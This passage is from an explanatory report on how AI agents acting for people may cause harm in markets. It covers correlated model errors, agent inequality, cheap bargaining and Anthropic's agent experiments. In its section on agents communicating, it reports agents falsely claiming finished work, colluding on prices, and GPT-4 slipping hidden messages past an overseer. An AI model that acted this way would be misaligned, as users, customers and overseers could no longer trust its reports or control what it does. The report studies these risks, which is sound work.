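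Testing agents together is possible but difficult. Ten agents can be combined into 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the results may change whenever a company updates one of them. Companies would also have to let competitors test their agents, perhaps before release, and Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to make this harder. They suggest governments could help arrange such tests.

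Developers have since begun to study groups of agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports on such work, but the company says it is still very unsure what will happen at scale. It also points out that existing institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough.

### Copies of one model

Few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, so most agents may end up running on a small number of similar models. Two shoppers who use different apps may then in effect have the same agent.

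Suppose 100 shoppers' agents see a new kind of fake listing, and each has a 10% chance of falling for it. If their mistakes are independent, about ten shoppers lose money. If the agents are copies that always react the same way, there is a 90% chance that nobody loses money and a 10% chance that all 100 do. The average number of victims is ten either way, but a payment company that can easily refund ten customers may have trouble refunding a hundred. A scammer who finds a listing that fools one copy can also use it on all the others.

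Hadfield and Koh make a similar point about prices. If many small buyers make independent mistakes, some buy too much and others too little, and prices still roughly reflect what people want. But a bias that all their agents share doesn't cancel out. If every agent slightly overrates the same brand, its price can rise even though nobody likes it any more than before.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how similar agents' errors are when they run on the same model. Ten such agents made forecasts and bet on them. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, ten agents are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9*r*) independent forecasters, which is ten if their errors are uncorrelated and one if they are identical. The correlation was about 0.68, so the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group they were right 67.6%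 of the time, no better than one agent working alone. Mixing models helped a little. Errors from different models had a correlation of about 0.40, which would make ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even closer agreement between different companies' models. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If three good forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three are wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the apparent excess of agreement can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline, such as one that allows for some questions being harder than others. So the high correlations show that models often fail together, but not that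 a more varied set of models would have failed less.

Similarity is sometimes useful. Three copies that all lean towards the earliest slot would solve the meeting problem without communicating. Similarity does harm when agents need to make different choices, as when a hundred buyers' agents all choose the same bicycle and write to its owner. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) suggests that agents struggle to spread out their choices when they all see the same information. The same concern arises in investing. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system that allocates money using 21 methods, each with its own agent, and warns that errors in a shared model could turn them into "a single hidden bet".

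*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's experiments also found that agents on the same model make similar choices, so one poor decision tends to recur across many of them. Better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research which found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Giving everyone the same agent is the simplest way to give them equally good ones, but it would make this problem worse.

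### Can agents talk their way out?

When two people bargain by letter, neither can see what the other is writing. AI agents can exchange thousands of messages in the time it takes to post a letter, and their developers can agree on shared rules for how they communicate. An optimist might therefore expect agents to have fewer of these failures than people do.

The optimist is probably right about miscoordination. One message solves the meeting problem, because once an agent announces a time, the others have no reason to choose a different one. Hammond and colleagues themselves expect miscoordination to decline as AI improves, except where agents have no time to talk or don't realise they need to. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats it as a technical problem that common standards can reduce.

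Agents may also be able to avoid the failed sale in a way that human delegates cannot. An agent is software, so another agent could in principle read its code before bargaining. Hadfield and Koh describe research on agents that choose their actions after reading each other's code. In the sale, both principals could use the rule "split evenly if the other agent has this same rule, and otherwise insist on 30". Two agents with this rule get 20 each. A principal who switched to a purely insistent agent would get nothing, and one who switched to a flexible agent would get 10, so neither has a reason to switch. However, each side must be sure that the code it reads is the code the other side is running, and companies like to keep their agents' instructions secret. Nobody had found a practical use for the idea when Hammond and colleagues wrote.

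Stubborn bargainers don't always end up deadlocked. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models people who can back down but lose something by doing so, and finds that those who know each other well agree at once. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which people bargained more fairly when they had to program an agent in advance, perhaps because they couldn't react in anger to the other side's offers. But it also cites studies in which delegation made people more selfish or more willing to cheat.

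The reply to this optimism is that the same abilities also help agents lie, threaten and collude. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that claims to have finished a job when it hasn't, and one that overstates its need for a shared resource. A common message format helps agents send such claims but doesn't help others check them.

Binding promises are also useful to criminals. Ransomware locks victims' files until they pay, and victims are more likely to pay if they are certain that the attacker will restore the files. Hammond and colleagues therefore call commitment "dual-use". An agent that can prove it will keep a bargain can usually also prove that it will carry out a threat.

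Collusion looks like the greatest danger of better communication between agents, because shops' agents could agree on prices through the same kind of channel that agents use to schedule a meeting. Reading the messages may not be enough to prevent this. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the weaker GPT-3.5.

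Copies of one model might be able to cooperate without a channel between them. Some philosophers argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, because it should expect the copy to choose as it does. If two haggling agents reasoned this way, they would split the 40 and both principals would gain. But if two shops' agents did, both would keep their prices high, and a customer would have only those two high prices to choose from, even with an equally good agent.

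## The view that harm comes from unequal agents

Many customers will not have an agent as good as the shop's, and some will have none. According to a third view, these differences do harm even when every agent is loyal to its user and the agents never interfere with each other. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for this view. Lewis Hammond, one of its four writers, also led the work on multi-agent risks, and the two views are compatible.

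### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp and colleagues describe three ways in which people's agents can be unequal. The most basic is availability, or whether someone can use an agent at all. A company must offer one where the person lives, the law must allow it, and the local network must be able to carry its traffic. The person must also be able to afford the agent, know how to use it, and speak a language it handles well. Weak mobile coverage alone can rule out using an agent. Lubnina (2026) reports in *«Воспользоваться ИИ-агентами смогут не все»* that analysts at the network equipment maker Cisco estimate that agents create 450% more traffic than a person does.

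Websites can also make a person's agent useless by blocking it. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that American law lets online platforms block agents almost freely, and that platforms often do so in secret. Other people choose not to use an agent, for ethical or practical reasons. Sharp and colleagues don't count that as a barrier, but the choice could put these people at a disadvantage if services start to expect everyone to have an agent.

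Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, disposition and ability to use tools such as databases and payment systems. Suppose two patients dispute the same hospital charge. One has an agent that can only draft a letter, while the other's can open the insurer's records, find the error and file the appeal. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, because tools determine whether an agent can act or only advise. Cheaper models could close the gap in intelligence by giving nearly everyone an intelligent agent, while the gap in tool use remains because only firms that pay can use the best databases.

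Quantity is the number of agents a person or organisation can use. A company could have a thousand agents check a thousand supply contracts for overcharging in one afternoon, while a customer has only one agent to check a phone bill. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved results on complex tasks, especially the harder ones. Several weaker agents can beat one stronger agent if they differ enough. Identical copies add much less, as with the ten forecasting agents that did no better than one. Extra agents should therefore help most when the work divides into separate pieces, as checking contracts does, or when each agent can hold its own place in a queue.

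All three depend partly on money. Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, warns that falling AI prices alone will not close the gap. Sharp and colleagues suggest that this is because harder tasks use more computing, and more capable models usually cost more per unit of computing. They expect most people to get a basic agent, but inequality to continue in the most valuable uses.

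### Why this differs from owning a better computer

Unequal access to computers and the internet is an old problem. Sharp and colleagues think AI agents add to it because people can delegate to them at scale and because agents can compete directly with each other.

Somebody with many agents is more like the manager of a large staff than a person with a faster computer, who still has to do the work. For example, a landlord with 500 flats and two employees might send every tenant the same rent increase because there is no time to do anything else. With agents, the landlord can negotiate all 500 renewals separately and learn from the replies how much each kind of tenant will accept, while a tenant negotiates one renewal a year and learns very little from it.

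In direct contest, agents bargain or bid against each other, so one user's gain can be another's loss. If a seller's agent gets $99 for a bicycle instead of $90, the extra $9 comes from the buyer. This differs from owning a faster computer, which doesn't usually make anyone else's slower.

A single sale like this arguably does no harm to society, since the bicycle still changes hands and the seller has the $9. The loss becomes more serious if the same people keep losing. A household that lost $9 in two deals a week would be $936 worse off after a year. Sharp and colleagues describe how such advantages can grow, as when a company's better agents attract more users, whose data then improve the agents further. They also note that the law addresses clear wrongs, whereas this kind of disadvantage may build up through many deals that are each lawful.

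Contests can also waste money. If the buyer and the seller each pay $5 for a better agent, they may spend $10 in total and still be as evenly matched as before.

People already tolerate large differences in professional help. Frazier (2026) points out in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* that landlords bring lawyers to eviction cases and tenants don't, and that the landlords win. Sharp and colleagues ask whether agents call for a stricter standard of fairness than lawyers do, but leave the question open. One reason for a stricter standard is that lawyers' fees limit what the rich can contest. It isn't worth hiring a lawyer to gain $9 on a bicycle, but an agent could make it worthwhile to fight over every such sum.

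The argument for this view relies more on how agents work than on measured losses. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that automated negotiation and large-scale delegation are still largely unmeasured, although early experiments such as Anthropic's Project Deal suggest that weaker agents get worse deals.

### How wide access could narrow existing gaps

Sharp and colleagues think agents could reduce inequality if good ones became widely available, and they do not predict that it will grow. Pattison and colleagues observe that wealthy people already have lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. A competent agent would therefore do more for someone who has never had such help. It could compare prices, point out a deceptive offer or challenge an unfair charge. A small company could use agents for work that once required a large staff.

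Public services may offer the clearest gains. Long forms and complicated rules are hardest on people with low incomes, and some of them never claim money they are entitled to. An agent could find benefits the user does not know about and fill in the forms.

Sharp and colleagues cite studies of firms in which simpler AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced staff. They say this may not carry over to agents, which can replace a worker's part in a task instead of helping with it. They also note that ChatGPT has spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries, partly because people can use it in ordinary language.

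How much a basic agent helps depends on the task. An agent that fills in a benefits form correctly has done all it needs to do, and the claimant loses nothing if a millionaire has a better one. In haggling, the result also depends on the other side's agent, so an agent that was good enough last year may lose to one the other side bought this year.

### Three questions to ask about any harm

The three views point to different causes, and imagining each cause away helps to tell them apart.

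- Would the harm remain if every party had an equally good agent? Here everyone gets an agent as good as the best one involved, including people who had none.
- Would it remain if the agent served its user perfectly? Such an agent knows what its user wants and pursues nothing else, but it is no cleverer than before.
- Would it remain if no other agent were acting? People then do whatever the other agents were doing.

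| Harm | With equally good agents? | With perfect service? | With no other agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent books a flight that lands after its user's last train home | Yes | No, it would know about the train | Yes |
| An agent steers its user to a product that pays the deployer a commission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two stubborn agents miss a deal that would have suited both users | Yes | Yes | Less often, because a person may give way |
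| Sellers' agents keep prices high | Yes | Yes, they are serving the sellers | Less often, because people would have to collude themselves |
| A weak agent overpays a strong one | No | Yes, a loyal agent can still be outwitted | No, unless the seller is a skilled haggler |
| A clinic that takes bookings only from agents turns away a person who has none | No | Yes, the person has no agent to serve them | Yes |

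The problems with the flight and the commission come from the gap between a person and their agent. Even the best agent cannot know about a train its user never mentioned. The missed deal and the high prices come from how several agents behave together.

Only the overpayment and clinic cases depend on inequality. The seller with the strong agent has a capability advantage, a gain from having the better agent. The clinic's other patients have an access advantage, a gain from being able to use agents, or more of them, when somebody else cannot.

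The buyer overpays only because the seller also has an agent and the two agents differ in skill. The overpayment would disappear if the seller had no agent or if the agents were equally skilled, but equal agents would let both sides keep the convenience of using one.

### Cases that are hard to sort

Suppose a cheap agent reads 12:30 a.m. as half past noon and its user misses a flight. The agent had correct information about what the user wanted and served no one else's interests, so perfect service as defined above would not have prevented the mistake. The user missed the flight because the agent was bad, not because other people had better ones. A richer user's agent would have read the time correctly, but nobody gained from the mistake, and the user would have missed the flight even if everyone else had the same cheap agent.

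Bargaining agents can make the same kind of mistake. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested AI models on supply contracts. Among the least capable models, 22.4% of the agreed deals included a contract that lost money for a party that accepted it, compared with 0.6% for mid-level models and none for the best. An agent that can work out its user's profit would refuse such a contract, however skilled its opponent. A minimum standard could therefore prevent these losses without making agents equal, but a competent agent could still get a smaller share of the profit than a more skilled one.

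A firm whose agents flood an office with claims is hard to classify for a different reason. Suppose an office can handle 1,000 claims a week and 500 households each send one, so all of them get an answer. Then a firm's agents send another 9,500, bringing the total to 10,000. If the office picks claims at random, each household's chance of an answer that week falls to 10%.

The harm began with the firm's access advantage, because it can use thousands of agents and a household cannot. Giving every household the same number of agents would make the harm worse, because the office would then have almost 4.8 million claims to sort. A limit on claims per person would help, and a fee might too, although it would be harder on poor households. Pattison and colleagues raise a similar concern about Wikipedia, whose volunteers banned an AI agent that was editing and creating articles in March 2026. The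 volunteers could deal with one such agent, but hundreds might overwhelm them.

When agents compete for something scarce, the harm from unequal access to agents is easy to confuse with the harm from the shortage itself. London has about 1,400 public tennis courts, and booking bots now take many of the reservations. Merklin (2026), in *Bots Gone Wild*, suspects that the bots get too much of the blame and that the problem may be a shortage of courts. If 100 people want ten courts, 90 of them will not play, whatever software they use, though wider access to agents could stop the same 90 from losing every week.

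The same issue arises with restaurant reservations. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, asks whether a person without an agent can still get a sought-after table. If everybody used one, diners might have fairer chances at the same few tables, but restaurants would have more requests to handle. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants are already struggling with automated bookings.

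People can also get unequal results from the same agent. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) tested 13 agents on choices of flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users than for others who made identical requests. Some did so even when the user had asked for the cheapest option, and more capable models did no better. These users had equally good agents but got different outcomes, so this belongs with the commission case.

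### Where wider access would help

Almost any competent agent would be enough for the clinic's patient, and the clinic could also help by keeping a phone line open. Sharp and colleagues discuss a proposal called universal basic agency, under which every citizen would be entitled to an agent of sufficient quality, even if others had better ones or more of them. The proposal draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that are useful to people whatever they want from life. A government could run a public agent or help people pay for private ones. Sharp and colleagues warn that a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, also worries that a few companies could gain extraordinary power by controlling everyone's agents. That could happen even if all of those agents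 were equally good.

A basic agent is less help to the buyer who overpays, because the result depends on the difference in ability between the two agents. Pattison and colleagues mention a proposal to certify agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability, though they don't expect an easy solution. A shop can remove the better agent's advantage in haggling by charging everyone the same posted price.

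Wider access would do little about the other four cases, and it could even let the deployer earn its commission on more purchases. Better shopping agents might weaken collusion, but only if they found a seller who was not colluding.

An experiment with simulated commuters shows how wider use can make things worse. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents on the same OpenAI model choose between two identical roads each day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of commuters on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When the agents received a daily tip about which road had been less crowded the day before, their trips averaged 64 minutes.

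The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch, so the quieter road might become congested. About 96% of the agents took the other road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any one of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching while the rest stayed. Few did, and the pattern lasted for 100 rounds.

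Groups made up only of people split almost evenly between the roads after the same warning. In mixed groups, the split became more uneven as the share of agents rose. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. Having an agent was a disadvantage here, and giving one to each of the five people would have removed the drivers who were using the emptier road. The result depends on the model and the message. Models from two other companies also shifted away from the quieter road but did not settle on one road in the same way.

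Better agents do not reliably reduce crowding either. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that more sophisticated agents could help or harm a group sharing a limited resource, depending on how much of the resource there was per agent.

Harms of this kind call for rules about who gets what. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that technical standards already cover how an agent reaches a resource, pays for it and proves its identity, but none settles who gets the resource when many agents request it. A court or a restaurant could hold a lottery with one entry per person, so that sending more agents would bring no advantage. In 2024, New York instead regulated companies that use bots to book coveted restaurant tables. Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, questions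 whether the new AI booking apps comply.

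## The view that agents will prevent more harm than they cause

Some economists and policy researchers expect AI agents to reduce harm overall. They accept that agents make mistakes and interfere with each other, but they give more weight to the losses people put up with today because avoiding them takes too much time.

Their main argument comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who wrote about such losses in 1960. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, explains it in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* with a polluter and a neighbour. If bargaining were cheap and easy, the two could agree on a payment without regulation. Some pollution might continue, but both would be better off than with a total ban or no limit. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) states two conditions for this result. The parties must know who holds which right, and transaction costs (the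 time and money spent on finding, bargaining over and enforcing a deal) must be low.

### A dispute over noise

Suppose a drummer has the right to practise at home on Tuesday evenings. An evening's practice is worth $40 to the drummer, and a quiet evening is worth $70 to the neighbour. If the neighbour pays the drummer $55 to skip one evening, each is $15 better off, for a total gain of $30.

They still have to raise the subject, agree on terms and make sure both keep to them. If that takes $50 of their time, the deal would leave them $20 worse off, so the neighbour puts up with the drums. If their agents can reach the same deal for $2, the two of them end up $28 better off.

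Now suppose the neighbour has a right to quiet instead. The drummer would have to pay at least $70 for an evening of drumming worth $40, so the evening is quiet. If bargaining costs $2, the evening is therefore quiet whoever holds the right, and the right only determines whether the neighbour has to pay for the quiet. If bargaining costs $50, the right also determines whether the drummer plays.

Krier admits that who holds a right at the start can matter even when bargaining is easy. A neighbour with only $30 to spare could not buy the quiet evening, however much they valued it, and an equally good agent would not give them more money. People also tend to ask for more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. Krier would leave the choice of starting rights to existing law and democratic politics.

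### How agents make deals cheaper

Agents can make it easier to find someone to do business with. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who stays with her tax preparer because she would have to explain her finances again to a new one. Her agent could give those details to several preparers. Rothschild and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, expect easier communication between customers and businesses to change the economy more than the time agents save on existing tasks. It could make very small payments practical, such as paying for one article instead of subscribing to a newspaper.

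Bargaining also becomes cheaper because an agent's time costs little. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a home to rent in summer 2027, while keeping many other negotiations open. Most people buy a home about once a decade, often from somebody with far more practice. An agent that draws on millions of past sales could make up for their inexperience.

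Agents also have the time to discuss more than the price. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that when two sides split a single sum, one gains only what the other loses, whereas bargaining over several things at once can help both. The drummer might give up Tuesdays in return for Saturday afternoons, when the neighbour is out.

Enforcing the bargain cheaply is harder, since nobody would go to court over $55. Krier suggests that software could hold the payment until the drummer has kept the bargain, and that people who break promises would get a bad reputation. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* introduces a test of whether self-interested agents can cooperate through contracts they negotiate and carry out themselves.

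With these costs lower, markets could also use better rules. Shahidi and colleagues mention a 1962 method for matching people, such as workers and employers, so that no two would both prefer each other to their matches. It requires everyone to rank their options, which is exhausting when there are thousands. An agent could work out the ranking from a description of what its user likes. Agents could also ask awkward questions. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of what the employer will infer, but if every applicant's agent asked, the employer could infer nothing from the question.

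Obadia (2026) writes in a research plan for the British funding agency ARIA that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs. Shahidi and colleagues are more cautious and say that only evidence can settle whether people will be better off overall.

### Deals among thousands of people

Krier wants to use the same method where governments now make rules. In one example, a delivery lorry is about to enter a street where a child has asthma, and the residents' agents ask for a clean-air fee. If the fee is $6 and a detour costs $4, the lorry's agent chooses the detour. The residents' agents let a neighbour in labour through for free on her way to hospital. Agents could also help 10,000 residents agree on one price for accepting a factory's pollution. Residents of poor areas seldom manage this now, because organising so many people costs too much.

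Bargaining in large groups has a problem that bargaining between two neighbours doesn't. Suppose a developer would pay up to $150,000 to put up an ugly building, and each of 100 homeowners would accept $1,000. The project should go ahead, because the developer would pay $50,000 more than the owners need. But if everyone has to agree, one owner can hold out for $51,000 while the other 99 accept $1,000. If two owners try this, the total comes to $200,000, the deal fails and nobody gets anything. Faster agents would not solve this problem, because owners could still use them to make excessive demands.

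Krier's solution is for each owner to privately enter the lowest price they would accept. Software then combines these prices into a single offer to the developer, and all the owners receive the same payment. Krier argues that exaggerating would not increase anyone's payment and might lose them the deal. This is true for most of the owners. But if all must accept the same payment, it has to be at least as high as the highest price entered, so the owner who entered that price could gain by exaggerating. Krier also proposes taxing people on the values they claim, so an owner who blocked the building by valuing a house at $10 million would pay tax on $10 million.

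Some agreements fail even if bargaining takes no time or money. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes firms that replace workers with AI. Those workers then have less to spend, so sales fall at other firms as well. All the firms might do better if they automated less, but each does better still by automating while the others hold back. Easier negotiation doesn't remove this incentive to break an agreement.

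### Agents and the power of platforms

Platforms such as Amazon and Expedia bring buyers and sellers together, decide how they may deal with each other and charge for the service. Rothschild and colleagues argue that both sides would need platforms less if any shopper's agent could talk directly to any seller's agent. People might still want a platform to check sellers or settle disputes, but they could switch platforms so easily that platforms would have to charge less.

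Besides hoping for lower fees, Pattison and colleagues expect agents to make it easier to leave a service, and to help users with the same complaint find each other and leave together. An agent could also pick out what its user wants to read, whereas many websites are designed to hold readers' attention for as long as possible.

These benefits depend on who controls the agent. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes agents that serve a platform from "agent advocates", which act only for their users. It predicted that the first successful agents would serve platforms, because platforms already have the users and the data. Meta's Muse fits at least part of that prediction, since a platform company runs it. An agent that has learned its user's habits over several years may be harder to leave than a website, so agents could increase the power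 of platforms. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want the public to have access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns. They also want common technical standards and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a website should normally be able to send an agent instead. Agents would have to identify themselves, and platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents. A platform could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and only as much as necessary. Pattison and colleagues compare agents to screen readers and ad blockers, which also change how a person uses a website.

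Platforms have some reasonable objections. Several told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request can cause 20 times as much traffic as a person, and the proposal would let them limit agents to control the cost. A platform that admits only approved agents can also keep out fraudulent ones, and Rothschild and colleagues suggest it could insure users against mistakes. Users would then have to accept the platform's choice of whom their agents may deal with.

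### What should we compare agents with?

In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, Rothschild argues that researchers should compare an agent with the people and systems it would replace, rather than with a perfect agent, as they often do. An agent may misjudge what its user wants, for example, because the user doesn't know either.

Whether an agent's choice counts as a harm depends on what it is compared with. Shahidi and colleagues cite research on firms that profit because customers choose phone contracts that don't suit their usage. Suppose a customer pays $60 a month when a $40 contract would do, and an agent switches them to one for $45. The customer now pays $180 a year less than before, but $60 a year more than they would with the best contract.

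The same reasoning applies to hidden fees and unclaimed benefits. An agent that finds a $500 benefit but misses another worth $200 has made a serious mistake, but a claimant who would have applied for neither is $500 better off. In some markets, human advice is also easy to improve on. A mechanic can recommend a repair the car doesn't need, and estate agents get better prices for their own homes than for their clients'.

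The argument is persuasive for tasks like these, but it doesn't justify every failure. Rothschild agrees that the stakes rise considerably once an agent can complete a transaction. Comparing one customer with and without an agent also doesn't show what happens when everybody has one. Agents in some simulated markets have come close to the best possible outcome, but results depend heavily on the market's rules.

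### What the user still has to explain

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Much of it is hard to put into words, and people discover some of it only when they have to choose. Krier uses this argument to support bargaining between agents, since each agent would know its own user.

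Knowledge Problem's *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* summarises a reply by the economist Lynne Kiesling, the philosopher Brennan McDavid and the engineer David Chassin. They agree that agents can make markets work better, but argue that the problem of scattered knowledge moves into the relationship between user and agent. In their example, a household's agent buys electricity, charges the car and adjusts the heating overnight, and the family wakes up to a lower bill and wonders what the agent did and why. The family may find out what it wanted only when it sees a result it dislikes.

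As bargaining gets cheaper, other costs start to decide whether a deal is worthwhile. Kiesling and colleagues name the costs of specifying what the agent should do, monitoring it and settling who is liable. In the noise dispute, the neighbour's agent has to be told that quiet is worth $70 on a Tuesday and perhaps nothing when the neighbour is away. If the two users spend time worth $35 explaining such things and checking the result, the deal costs $37 in total and is again not worth making.

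Optimists can reply that people need to explain most of this only once. Spread over ten similar deals, the $35 comes to $3.50 per deal, and each deal still leaves the neighbours $24.50 better off. This works best when preferences stay the same. Kiesling and colleagues doubt that better models will ever remove the problem entirely, because people keep learning what they want.

### Cheap demands

An agent that can propose a fair deal for $2 can also make an unfair demand for $2. For example, someone who doesn't play the drums could threaten to start unless the neighbour pays $30. If one neighbour in ten gives in, each threat brings in $3 on average, which is a profit if the threat costs $2 to make but a heavy loss if it costs $50. The cost of bargaining used to prevent useful deals, but it also protected people from threats like this.

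Shahidi and colleagues note that actions such as applying for a job also have value as signals. An employer could once assume that someone who put effort into a careful letter wanted the job. When an agent can write a thousand careful letters, the employer has more to read and learns less from each.

In Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, the economist Alex Imas and the writer Rohit Krishnan simulated this problem using AI agents to play customers looking for contractors. AI made better matches when it worked out what customers wanted from their own descriptions instead of from a standard form. But when every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests and the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%. They therefore answered only about 10 requests for every 48 they had answered before. The net benefit to the market fell by 88%.

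Imas and Krishnan then added prices, which let customers show how much they wanted a match, and this recovered most of the loss. The simulation supports both sides of the argument, because agents were useful but giving one to everybody was harmful until the rules changed. The figures come from an artificial market and do not predict what would happen in a real one.

A charge for contacting people could also work in the noise dispute. If each message cost $5, the threat that brings in $3 would lose money, while the honest deal would still leave the neighbours $23 better off. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to introduce such charges or limits. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets websites charge AI systems for reading their pages. Identity checks would also help, because one person posing as a thousand could otherwise get around a limit on messages per person.

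### The harms that optimists accept

Optimists do not all worry about the same harms, but between them they accept most of those that other researchers raise.

| Harm they accept | Remedy they propose | Would it remain if everyone had an equally good agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents flood people with messages and applications | Charges, limits and identity checks (Shahidi and colleagues) | Yes |
| One owner blocks a deal to get more money | A joint offer and a tax on claimed values (Krier) | Yes |
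| Firms make prices harder to compare, or charge each customer as much as they will pay | Agents that withhold some information about their users (Shahidi and colleagues) | Yes, though good agents may limit it |
| A platform's agent favours the platform | Agents that users control, and rules against shutting them out (Kapoor and colleagues) | Yes, if platforms control the agents |
| Some people have no agent or a weak one | A free basic agent (Krier), or dealing only with agents of similar ability (Kapoor and colleagues) | No |
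| Someone sets out to cause a catastrophe, such as a pandemic | Laws that the state enforces, since nobody can bargain over this (Krier) | Yes |

Krier compares the free basic agent to a public defender, the lawyer the state provides for people who can't afford one. Governments could pay for it with vouchers, which would be generous for healthcare or legal help but would not cover arguments about parking. Alternatively, everyone could receive an allowance of computing power to spend as they like. Krier expects the cost to fall towards zero as agents become ordinary products, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The phone comparison is weaker for haggling, because a billionaire can pay for more computing power on each deal.

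Matching agents by ability deals with haggling more directly, and Kapoor and colleagues think it might also discourage people from spending more and more on better agents. But a shopper with a basic agent could not buy from a shop with a better one unless the shop agreed to use a weaker agent for that sale.

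## Do agents know what their users want, and can users check their work?

Optimists expect each agent to know what its user wants, and today's consumer products rely on users to catch mistakes before they approve a purchase. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, ran experiments relevant to both assumptions, in which nobody tried to mislead the agents. Several companies also lost data that year because an agent had access to far more than its task required.

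### Trading books after a five-minute chat

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a small market for unwanted books. Employees in six of the company's offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Each employee's Claude agent then pitched the book, haggled and made deals with other agents on an open trading floor. Anthropic hoped each employee would leave with a book to enjoy over the summer.

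The researchers also had every employee rank ten books by interest, which let them score the agents. Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agent and the employee put the same book first in 61% of them, or about 27. Guessing would get half the pairs right, so the chat helped the agents get about five more right.

Anthropic considers this result surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation. Perfect agreement would be a harsh standard, because someone ranking the same ten books again a month later might order them differently. It would be fairer to compare the agent with a bookseller who had also talked to the person for five minutes.

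If an agent that is right 61% of the time swaps its user's book for one it ranks higher, the user would still rather have kept the old book in 39% of swaps. Every swap involves two users, so if the two agents' errors are independent, both users gain in only 37% of swaps and both lose in 15%. Agents could do better by trading only when they see a big difference between two books, since they are probably right more often in those cases.

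The agents traded well, but the market still fell short, mostly because they lacked information about the participants, according to Anthropic. For example, a user might tell the agent that they love Roman history but not which books about it they have already read. The agent could then negotiate a good deal on one of those books.

The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, which would be impossible with human traders. An agent's negotiating results depended more on its model than on its instructions. For a user who wants better terms, the choice of model therefore matters more than the wording of the instructions.

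Better terms don't help a user much if the agent gets the wrong book. Giving everyone the best model would even out their bargaining skill, and the model might also learn more about each user from the same chat. But this harm would mostly remain, because no model can work out what a person has already read if the subject never came up.

The participants worked for the company that makes the agents, and each had only one book at stake. Taste in books is also harder to describe than a shoe size, so agents may do better with purchases with clear requirements.

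### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

People who can't tell an agent everything beforehand could correct it as it works, provided they keep making up their own minds. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts do this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* They recruited 50 people who practise causal inference (working out from data whether one thing causes another). Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, studying an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

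*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions the analysts had to make and the two options for each. A competent analyst could defend either option.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare their results and adjust for differences between the farms | Compare how much each group's results changed over time |
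| Which farms to cover | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight them | By how much they produce | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | Expand the programme | End it |

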